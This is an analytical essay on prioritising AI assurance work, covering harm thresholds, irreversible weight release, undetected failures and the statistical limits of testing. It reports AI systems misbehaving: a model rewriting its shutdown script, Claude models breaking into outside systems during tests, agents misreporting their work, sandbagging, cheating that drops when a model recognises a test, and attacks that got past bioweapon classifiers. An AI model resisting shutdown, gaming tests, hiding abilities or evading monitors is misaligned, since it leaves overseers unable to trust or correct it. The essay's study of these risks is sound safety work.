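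Two software accidents help illustrate these cut-offs. In 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost perhaps $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Barrett and colleagues cite both as clear cases of severe harm from one ordinary change, although Knight's loss is less than half their cut-off. The CrowdStrike damage is well above that cut-off but well below OpenAI's.

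SB 53 might not apply if an AI agent caused a repeat of the CrowdStrike accident. Most of the damage was lost business, which may not count as property damage. The law also covers only harm caused by expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. An accidental error in an update that a person approved fits none of these. Yet Barrett and colleagues warn that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm.

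DeepMind's definition leaves out harms that already happen regularly, such as the crash of a self-driving car. DeepMind excludes them because its paper concerns dangers to humanity. But a developer that used the definition to allocate its whole safety budget would give no priority to failures that carmakers treat as the worst possible.

These cut-offs serve particular purposes and were never meant to guide how a developer divides its budget. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy, by making companies disclose their practices and letting government bodies check them. Britain has not settled how much harm is acceptable either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which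 is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

The coding company's deleted database falls below every threshold in the table, so the company needs its own, perhaps any loss that would close the business or injure a person. It can then add the carmakers' other two scales, exposure and people's ability to step in, as Barrett and colleagues did for Gemini. They rated severity as high based on DeepMind's own description. They found that exposure could also be high if all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model, and they were uncertain whether people could step in. They concluded that the safety case needed far more rigour than DeepMind had published.

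### Small harms to a billion people

Suppose a chatbot with a billion users wastes one minute of each user's time every week. The total is about 1,900 years of human life a week. At $10 an hour, the loss reaches $1 billion in six weeks, without any incident that someone could report.

Suppose instead that the chatbot's bad advice seriously injures one user in a million. That is 1,000 people, twenty times California's number, but a "single incident" rule excludes them too, because the injuries happen in 1,000 separate conversations.

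The case for adding such harms together is that they all follow from one decision, the developer's choice to release a particular version. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together the presses leave the victims in agony, and it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that because AI is so widely used and works so fast, harms may occur on a huge scale very quickly. It adds that the risks are especially acute for minorities. An average over all users would hide this.

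T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example on the other side. A technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room is receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that the station must rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. If that is right, a billion wasted minutes may never add up to one death. Adding up small harms also has a practical problem. With a billion users, an annoyance worth one dollar to each comes to $1 billion, so nearly every property would cross the line and the line would no longer help anyone choose between them.

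Scanlon's argument applies to the wasted minutes but not to the 1,000 injuries, because each injured person has as strong a complaint as if all of them had been hurt in one explosion. A rule for emergencies may need the single-incident condition, since an explosion can overwhelm hospitals and scattered injuries usually don't. But it is hard to see why scattered injuries should count for less when deciding what to assure.

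This doesn't mean they need the same kind of evidence. A failure that happens thousands of times leaves data, so a developer can estimate its rate, change the model and see whether the rate falls. Flattery is one such failure, and OpenAI made this kind of correction in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Frequent failures that add up to a lot of harm are a good reason to spend money on measurement, but if a single failure would cause a loss nobody could bear, developers need evidence before it ever happens.

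### The extra cost of an act that nobody can undo

Whether a failure can be left to heuristics should depend on its permanence as well as its severity, because people can recover from some very severe failures. Two 1974 papers, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why permanence should count separately. The standard example is wild land that somebody wants to develop. Nobody knows how much future generations will value it, and development is permanent. If people will know more later, preserving the land now has additional value because it keeps the choice open.

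The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. Suppose publication brings benefits worth $10 million in each of two years. There is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and if it is, misuse costs $50 million in the second year if the weights are public. The developer will know whether the model is dangerous by the end of the first year. It could instead host the model on its own computers for the first year, which brings only half the benefits but lets it withdraw the model before the misuse begins.

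| Choice | First year | Second year, on average | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | $10m | $10m − 0.3 × $50m = −$5m | $5m |
| Wait, then publish if safe | 0 | 0.7 × $10m = $7m | $7m |
| Host for a year, then publish if safe | $5m | 0.7 × $10m = $7m | $12m |

A developer that compares only the first two rows will publish now and expect to gain $5 million. But if it waits, it can expect $7 million. Without the new knowledge, waiting would be worth nothing, because publishing in the second year would lose $5 million on average. The whole $7 million comes from learning. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Publishing now gives up that value, so it is worthwhile only if its expected gain exceeds $7 million. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion,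 since the developer in this example cares only about averages.

Permanence changes the decision only when the chance of danger is between 25% and 40%. In that range, a simple expected-loss calculation favours publishing now, but waiting is better once the value of learning is included. Below 25%, publishing now is better even with learning included. Above 40%, publishing now loses money on average, so the simple calculation already rules it out.

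The result also depends on how much a year of waiting would reveal. If the year's tests catch only half of dangerous models, the value of waiting falls from $7 million to $1 million, and the developer should publish at once. In this example, waiting is better only if the tests catch at least five in six dangerous models. Fisher and Hanemann (1987), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can discover a model's dangers only by publishing it, they learn nothing by waiting a year. Hosting the model first partly solves this problem, because the developer can learn from real use while it can still stop.

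The example also shows how much assurance is worth. Suppose an audit could establish today, with certainty, whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then release a safe model at once, which would bring the expected total to $14 million. That is $7 million more than waiting, so the audit is worth up to $7 million. A trial that the developer can reverse partly substitutes for this expensive evidence. If the developer can host the model for a year instead of waiting, the same audit is worth only $3.5 million. The total with the audit rises to $15.5 million in that case, because even a dangerous model can earn $5 million as a hosted service in the first year.

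Money spent on assurance is itself hard to recover. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the 1974 argument with Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment, where waiting also has value if the investment is irreversible and its returns are uncertain. A company that pays for a long audit of a model it will replace in three months may regret it, especially if audit methods are improving. This is a fair reason to postpone the audit, provided the company also postpones whatever the audit was meant to make safe.

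### When failures can be trained away

The opposite case is a property where no single failure matters much. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. The developer then doesn't have to foresee difficult cases. When a new kind of task appears, the model does badly until the developer retrains it on its bad decisions, but this does little harm. The main remaining problem is to find a good objective, a way of scoring decisions that reflects what people want.

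Christiano states this as a formula. The aim is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a model that always acts as intended, on the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

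Christiano bounds the total loss by comparing the real model with the ideal one at each step and assuming ideal behaviour from then on. The single-step losses add up exactly to the total, and a standard result about learning from a stream of data limits their sum. That result holds for convex problems, which roughly means that the error has a single valley for training to descend into. The error of a neural network doesn't have this shape. Christiano acknowledges that the bound is usually unprovable for neural networks and relies on an informal argument that something similar should hold.

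If this is right, expensive guarantees are necessary only where one failure, or a few, would be too many. This is probably the best argument for relying on heuristics, and it describes house style well. For the other properties, the argument depends on three assumptions.

**Someone can see the failures.** The developer has to score decisions correctly to train bad ones away. If users rate flattery highly, retraining on those ratings makes it worse. False reports cause a similar problem, because a developer may reward the agent for work it never did. A later comment under Christiano's post claims that existing techniques solve the low-stakes problem. That seems premature, given how often the agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions misreported their own work.

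**Correction is quick.** At 10,000 tasks a day and one retraining a week, k is 70,000. If a bad decision costs at most a dollar, no more than $70,000 is at risk between retrainings, which many companies could accept. But the formula guarantees very little at that speed. The total loss can never exceed ρT, so if the constant hidden in "of the order of" is one, the bound adds information only once T is greater than k², which is 4.9 billion tasks, or more than 1,300 years of work. With retraining every hour, it would take 17 days. This is a crude reading of a worst-case formula, and real systems may learn much faster, but it shows how much the bound's usefulness depends on the delay.

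**Errors may not stay small and separate.** All copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. The CrowdStrike update would have been a minor problem on one computer, but it was a disaster because 8.5 million received it. For a widely used model, ρ should therefore be the total harm from a bad update across every copy, which may be enormous even if the harm from each output is trivial. Developers can reduce ρ by releasing updates to a few users first.

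Errors can also accumulate slowly. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand, even if every change is slow and small. Barrett and colleagues describe how this could happen inside an AI company. Staff rely more and more on a model, the company's safety checks weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness. No single decision in this process would look worth auditing.

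Deleting production data fails Christiano's test because a single decision can cost millions. Helping with a biological weapon also fails. Individual acts of sabotage may be small, but sabotage fails because it is hard to see and an agent that writes training code could interfere with the process meant to correct it. Christiano's definition explicitly excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training.

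### Restoring the system and undoing the harm

People can overestimate how reversible a failure is if they look only at the software. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in under an hour and a half, but technicians then had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Knight Capital could switch off its faulty code, but it couldn't take back the trades it had already made. If the coding agent falsifies an experiment, the company can restore the original files in minutes, but it can't as easily recover the months that another team spent building on the false result.

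Money can make up for some harms that nobody can undo. A refund may satisfy a customer who loses a day's business. Money helps much less when a person's medical records become public, and it can't restore a life. So when the company rates how reversible a failure is, it should ask what the injured person would get back and how soon.

Making an action easier to reverse often costs less than proving that it will never happen. A database can hold deleted tables for 30 days before erasing them, and the company can keep backups that the agent's passwords don't reach. Staff can then undo a mistaken deletion in a few hours. The company still needs evidence that the backups are really separate and that staff have recently restored one, but these are smaller and more familiar things to check. The 30-day hold also doesn't help if someone discovers the deletion on day 40.

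### Publishing a model's weights

Developers cannot take back published weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, explains that anyone can download and modify them. Copies remain even if the developer removes the files from its website. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes released models as impossible to contain and notes that others can retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards.

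Permanence alone doesn't justify an expensive audit. Publishing a weak model is just as irreversible as publishing a strong one, but it may do no harm. Publication also has large benefits, which people forgo while waiting in the two-year example. As Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out, publication gives startups, teachers and governments tools they would otherwise lack, and it lets independent researchers test the models directly.

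Publishing a model's weights changes which evidence counts, because the filters that a developer runs around its hosted model don't come with the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A developer that had tested only the hosted version would have underestimated the published model's rate of this behaviour by a factor of more than three.

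DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes most of its models, adopted a policy on 3 December 2026 that takes account of this. Approval for a hosted service no longer covers publication of the weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, reports that the company will test every model it plans to publish without the service's guardrails, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then compares the model with others:

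- L1: weaker than the best published model. DeepSeek may publish it after the normal safety tests.
- L2: at least as strong as the best published model, but weaker than the best hosted ones. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3: at least as strong as the best hosted models. The company must also record evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

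This sensibly concentrates effort on the releases that add most to what people can already download, since withholding a model prevents little misuse if a stronger one is freely available. The weakness is that once any company publishes a stronger model, later models that would have been L2 become L1 and need less evidence, even though they are no less dangerous. The levels measure the harm that one more release would add, and nobody in the scheme is responsible for the total harm. DeepSeek's own staff also decide what margin is sufficient, although outside experts may join the committee.

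Competition also limits what waiting can achieve. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a rival will publish something equivalent in six months, a developer that holds back its model gains only six months. That may still be valuable if software companies use the time to fix the flaws the model could find.

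*Guardrails for growth*, which the British committee published on 18 November 2026, calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible release. It lists their absence separately from other gaps, such as the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of power to halt a deployment. This makes sense because a power to halt is of little use once thousands of people have the model's files. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* on 30 November that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles.

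Britain can do only part of this alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. American law has limits too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still help only if governments apply them at the right points.

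## Which failures would go unnoticed?

Retraining can only remove failures that somebody notices. A month without complaints about house style means the agent followed it, because lapses are easy to see. A month without signs of sabotage is much weaker evidence that the agent is honest, because it could be sabotaging code in ways nobody has spotted.

### How much a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent has a habit of sabotage. It watches the agent for three months and sees nothing wrong. Call d the chance that a sabotaging agent would have given itself away at least once in that time. An honest agent always has a clean record (ignoring false alarms), and a sabotaging agent has one with probability 1 − d. The probability of sabotage after a clean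 record is then:

0.05 × (1 − d) / (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95)

| Chance that sabotage would have shown (d) | Probability of sabotage after a clean record |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5% |

The clean record lowers the company's estimate of the risk almost tenfold if 90% of failures would show, but barely changes it if only 10% would.

Waiting longer may not help. With d at 10%, the company would need 22 clean quarters in a row, or five and a half years, to learn as much as from one clean quarter with d at 90%. This calculation assumes that each quarter brings a fresh chance of discovery. If the agent plants its weaknesses in code that nobody reviews, they will be just as well hidden next quarter, and the company has to look somewhere else.

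A failure can go unnoticed because nobody looks for it, because the harm comes late or in small pieces, or because the system behaves differently when tested. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

### Nobody looks

On 18 July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

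Anyone who opened that record could have seen the tip. Marking it as spam kept it out of the investigation, but also away from detectives who might have questioned it. One false tip did little damage, but a long delay does more harm when a failure repeats. A failure that happens ten times a day will have happened 10 times if someone catches it after one day, and 810 times if they catch it after 81 days.

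A developer also can't count on the victims to report a break-in. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during security tests, and that two of the companies didn't notice. Anthropic found these break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model received, wrote and did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that this search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. One of those runs, from January 2026, contained a fourth break-in, which Anthropic found only in August.

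It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious. This result is more convincing than the first because the wider search found all four known incidents again, which gives some idea of d. But four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones. A developer can get a better estimate by planting harmless failures in its own records and counting how many its reviewers catch, which costs little compared with most kinds of assurance.

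### The harm comes late or in small pieces

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 disclosed a much longer gap. The company uses classifiers, separate models that judge conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

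No attack drew attention to the gap, but eleven months without one would be weak evidence that nobody had misused it. A person who got useful help would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so an attack might come years later.

Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and run Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written. This produced 1,197 high-risk flags, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 would have missed. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought. That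 seems right, because one blind spot is evidence that d is also lower elsewhere than the company thought.

Ordinary leaks can go unnoticed for a similar length of time. Suppose stolen customer records take 18 months on average to turn up in a fraud case, with the same chance of discovery every month. If leaks occur evenly over six months, only about 15% of them will have been discovered by the end of that period. A company with no known leaks after six months is therefore near the bottom of the table.

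Harm can also go unnoticed when it is spread across many tasks. Imagine an agent that normally succeeds at half of its research tasks but makes slightly less effort on safety research, where it succeeds 48% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would have to compare about 9,800 tasks of each type. If the success rate fell to 30%, about 90 of each would be enough. No single task would look suspicious in either case, so reading more transcripts wouldn't help much. The company needs to decide in advance what to measure and collect enough data.

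### The system behaves differently when tested

The old detection score in failure analysis rated how likely planned tests were to find a fault. A fault in a steering column doesn't depend on whether the car is being tested, but a language model may recognise a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it matters for safety if the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

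In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

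*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) shows that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from real ones. The classifiers also labelled existing safety tests as tests. The paper cites other work showing that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the exact purpose of an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

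Newer work suggests treating any single score with caution. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) combines tests that developers now report for their leading models with varied examples of real use. Which model had produced the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variance in the measurements, and could change which models ranked as most aware of being tested. A question that drew out awareness well in one model could leave another scoring near chance. So if a model appears unaware, the researchers may just have asked it the wrong way.

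Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the better experiments check whether it does. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly. Its rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that believing this made covert actions rarer, while believing the opposite made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests.

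An experiment in Anthropic's August report supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the result on a set of coding tasks. The model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that it was supposed to avoid cheating on the test. Before this training, the same change of wording made no significant difference. An announced test would therefore have understated how much the trained version cheated.

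Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. During one of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while uploading a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. There was clear evidence that the internet connection was real, and Anthropic judged the model's actions consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions. A model's written reasoning about its situation is therefore evidence of what it has recognised, but apparently not proof.

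### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, since a model that hid its knowledge of biology might be released with weaker safeguards. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a well-known example. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In the original 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99% to 34%.

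This shows that the model could underperform for a reason, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason. In another study the paper discusses, they told the model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. Neither experiment shows how often a model would do this unprompted. But the ability alone matters for deciding what to assure, because it limits what we can conclude from a low score.

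Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of them to sandbag, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Behavioural tests failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Further training worked better, because a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Developers can therefore use training to find out what a model can do, even when they can't tell whether it was hiding anything.

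A less demanding way to detect deliberate underperformance comes from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 25% right. Someone who gets ten or fewer right out of 100 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand times. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option C will score about 25%, so this check will miss it.

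### How Anthropic argues that the risk from hidden goals is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to reach a conclusion about misalignment despite these problems. It defines misalignment as anything in a model's processing that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model. The report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model could put too little effort into safety research, actively undermine that research, plant weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, escape with its own weights, run unnoticed inside the company, or interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

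Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into forms it has reason to believe exist and unknown forms, which it splits into pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it, but context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

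| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High: Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

Anthropic makes separate claims about the reversible and irreversible threats that safeguards would fail to prevent. A reversible threat, such as gradually corrupting research, would take many attempts. Many of these would happen where the company monitors its models, so at least one would probably raise an alarm, and staff could then repair the damage. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of 100 independent attempts is 99.4%. But a single attempt has only a 5% chance of detection, and finding it afterwards may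 be useless if nobody can undo the harm. In a 2025 pilot version of the report, Anthropic already regarded its evidence as more reassuring about long covert plans than about one-off actions.

The claim about irreversible threats therefore needs a different argument. Anthropic focuses on a model escaping with its weights or setting up a lasting hidden copy of itself inside the company, and argues that staff would probably stop either before it caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing, especially the assumption that an escape would be contained. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic went months without noticing that its security tests had internet access, which is a poor precedent for detecting either threat.

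Mowshowitz's objection to the split between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is also strong. A model could misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, which would be most of its working life, and still count as context-dependent. The claim that safeguards would probably limit unknown pervasive misalignment has a related problem. If such misalignment exists and nobody has found it, detection has already failed once, so the company should expect less from detection next time.

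Nearly all of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. The evidence is that they do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions and choosing safe moments to misbehave. If the claim is right, d is high, and the absence of alarming findings supports the other claims. If it is wrong, the company would see a clean record whether or not the models were misbehaving. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail, and lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

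The reasoning is partly circular, because a model that could hide its abilities might also hide its ability to do so. It still has some value, because a hidden ability is easier to test for than a hidden objective, especially with extra training of the model. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly relies on what the model is unable to do. Such arguments weaken as models improve, so developers have to repeat the tests with each new model.

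Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of the break-ins. Transcripts from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute existed when the risk report came out, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed them, so they weren't part of the argument. Anthropic later reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

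### Properties that other evidence depends on

The coding company can use the earlier numbers to estimate how much a dependence like this matters. Suppose its tests would expose sabotage 90% of the time in an agent that can't hide, but only 10% of the time in one that can. The company is 80% sure that its agent can't hide. If the chance of sabotage starts at 5%, a clean record lowers it to 1.35%, compared with 0.5% if the company were certain that the agent can't hide. About 70% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that it can.

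The company could improve its tests until they caught 99% of sabotaging agents that can't hide, missing a tenth as many as they do now. That would lower the risk to 0.98%. If it instead kept the same tests and gathered enough evidence about hiding to cut its doubt from 20% to 10%, the risk would fall slightly further, to 0.94%.

A property that other evidence depends on should get effort first, even if its own failures do little direct harm. To find such properties, the company can write down how it would learn that each property on its list had failed. Truthful reporting will come up in the answers for several other properties, which is a reason to move it up the list.

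If the company relies on an independent log that the agent can't edit or switch off, it can assure the log first instead of proving that the agent is truthful, which is much harder. Engineers can run known commands through every route and check that each one appears in the log. This might take only a few days, so the log can come first without taking the largest share of the budget. Anthropic's classifier gap shows what can happen without such a check, because the flag that removed the filter also removed the record that would have revealed the gap.

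A model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of bad intentions, has no such easy substitute. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it while still acting on them. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of scoring, but errors exposed it in 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Mythos 5, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report. These errors hurt nobody directly, but they weaken evidence that Anthropic uses for several other properties.

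### When someone is searching for the failure

Average-case tests, which draw tasks at random from ordinary use, estimate how often a failure happens by chance, so they mislead when someone is trying to cause it. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the company's filter on biological weapons. A test with 10,000 random phrasings has a 90% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who tries 1,000 random phrasings a day has an even chance of success after about ten weeks, and one who learns from each refusal may need far less time. Once a phrasing works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for these users may be close to 100%.

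Even a clean record against skilled attackers can go out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Using the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. A classifier that had survived a month of human attempts was therefore less secure than that record suggested.

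Adversarial pressure, or how hard someone is trying to make a property fail, should therefore be a separate criterion. It is high for biological weapons and for secrets, which outsiders have reason to steal. It is usually lower for database deletion, since most of the incidents Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no attacker. Nobody is trying to make house style fail, so random samples are good enough to check it.

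Training selects for behaviour that scores well, so it can produce an agent that passes a sabotage test without having the property the test was meant to measure. If the company keeps retraining its agent until a sabotage test finds nothing, it may only have taught the agent to pass that test. The company should keep some tests out of training entirely and put more trust in those.

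## How far can testing go?

Even if the company keeps its best tests out of training and the agent passes every one, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate the company can claim.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails each task with probability p, and no task affects the next, its chance of passing n tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. To find the limit, the company solves:

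(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30 runs without a failure, the rule gives 10%, close to the 11% that Wang and colleagues calculated with a slightly different interval.

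The sample safety case for the coding agent allowed one unapproved deletion in ten million tasks. To show this by testing alone, the company would need 30 million tasks without an unapproved deletion, which is more than eight years of the agent's work at 10,000 tasks a day. If the agent fails once along the way, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the company needs 47 million tasks. If engineers fix the cause of that failure, they have a new system, so strictly they should restart the count from zero.

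To show a failure rate of at most one per billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

One failure in a billion queries sounds similar but is much easier to test, because a computer can answer queries quickly. At a tenth of a cent each, 3 billion queries would cost $3 million. Marking the answers is harder. At one minute per answer, it would occupy 25,000 people for a year, so the developer needs an automatic judge. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n, but if it always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no evidence about that kind, however many queries the developer runs.

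### What engineers concluded in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and found that exposing the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly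 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take only 16 days. They thought few real-time systems were like this. The coding company's approval service might be, since staff can send it simulated deletion requests. At 100 requests a second, the service would process 3 million in just over eight hours, enough to support a claim of one failure in a million requests.

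Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to show that someone who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another million.

Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester runs a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The tester has to be 46% sure of that before the test begins, because the test adds only four percentage points.

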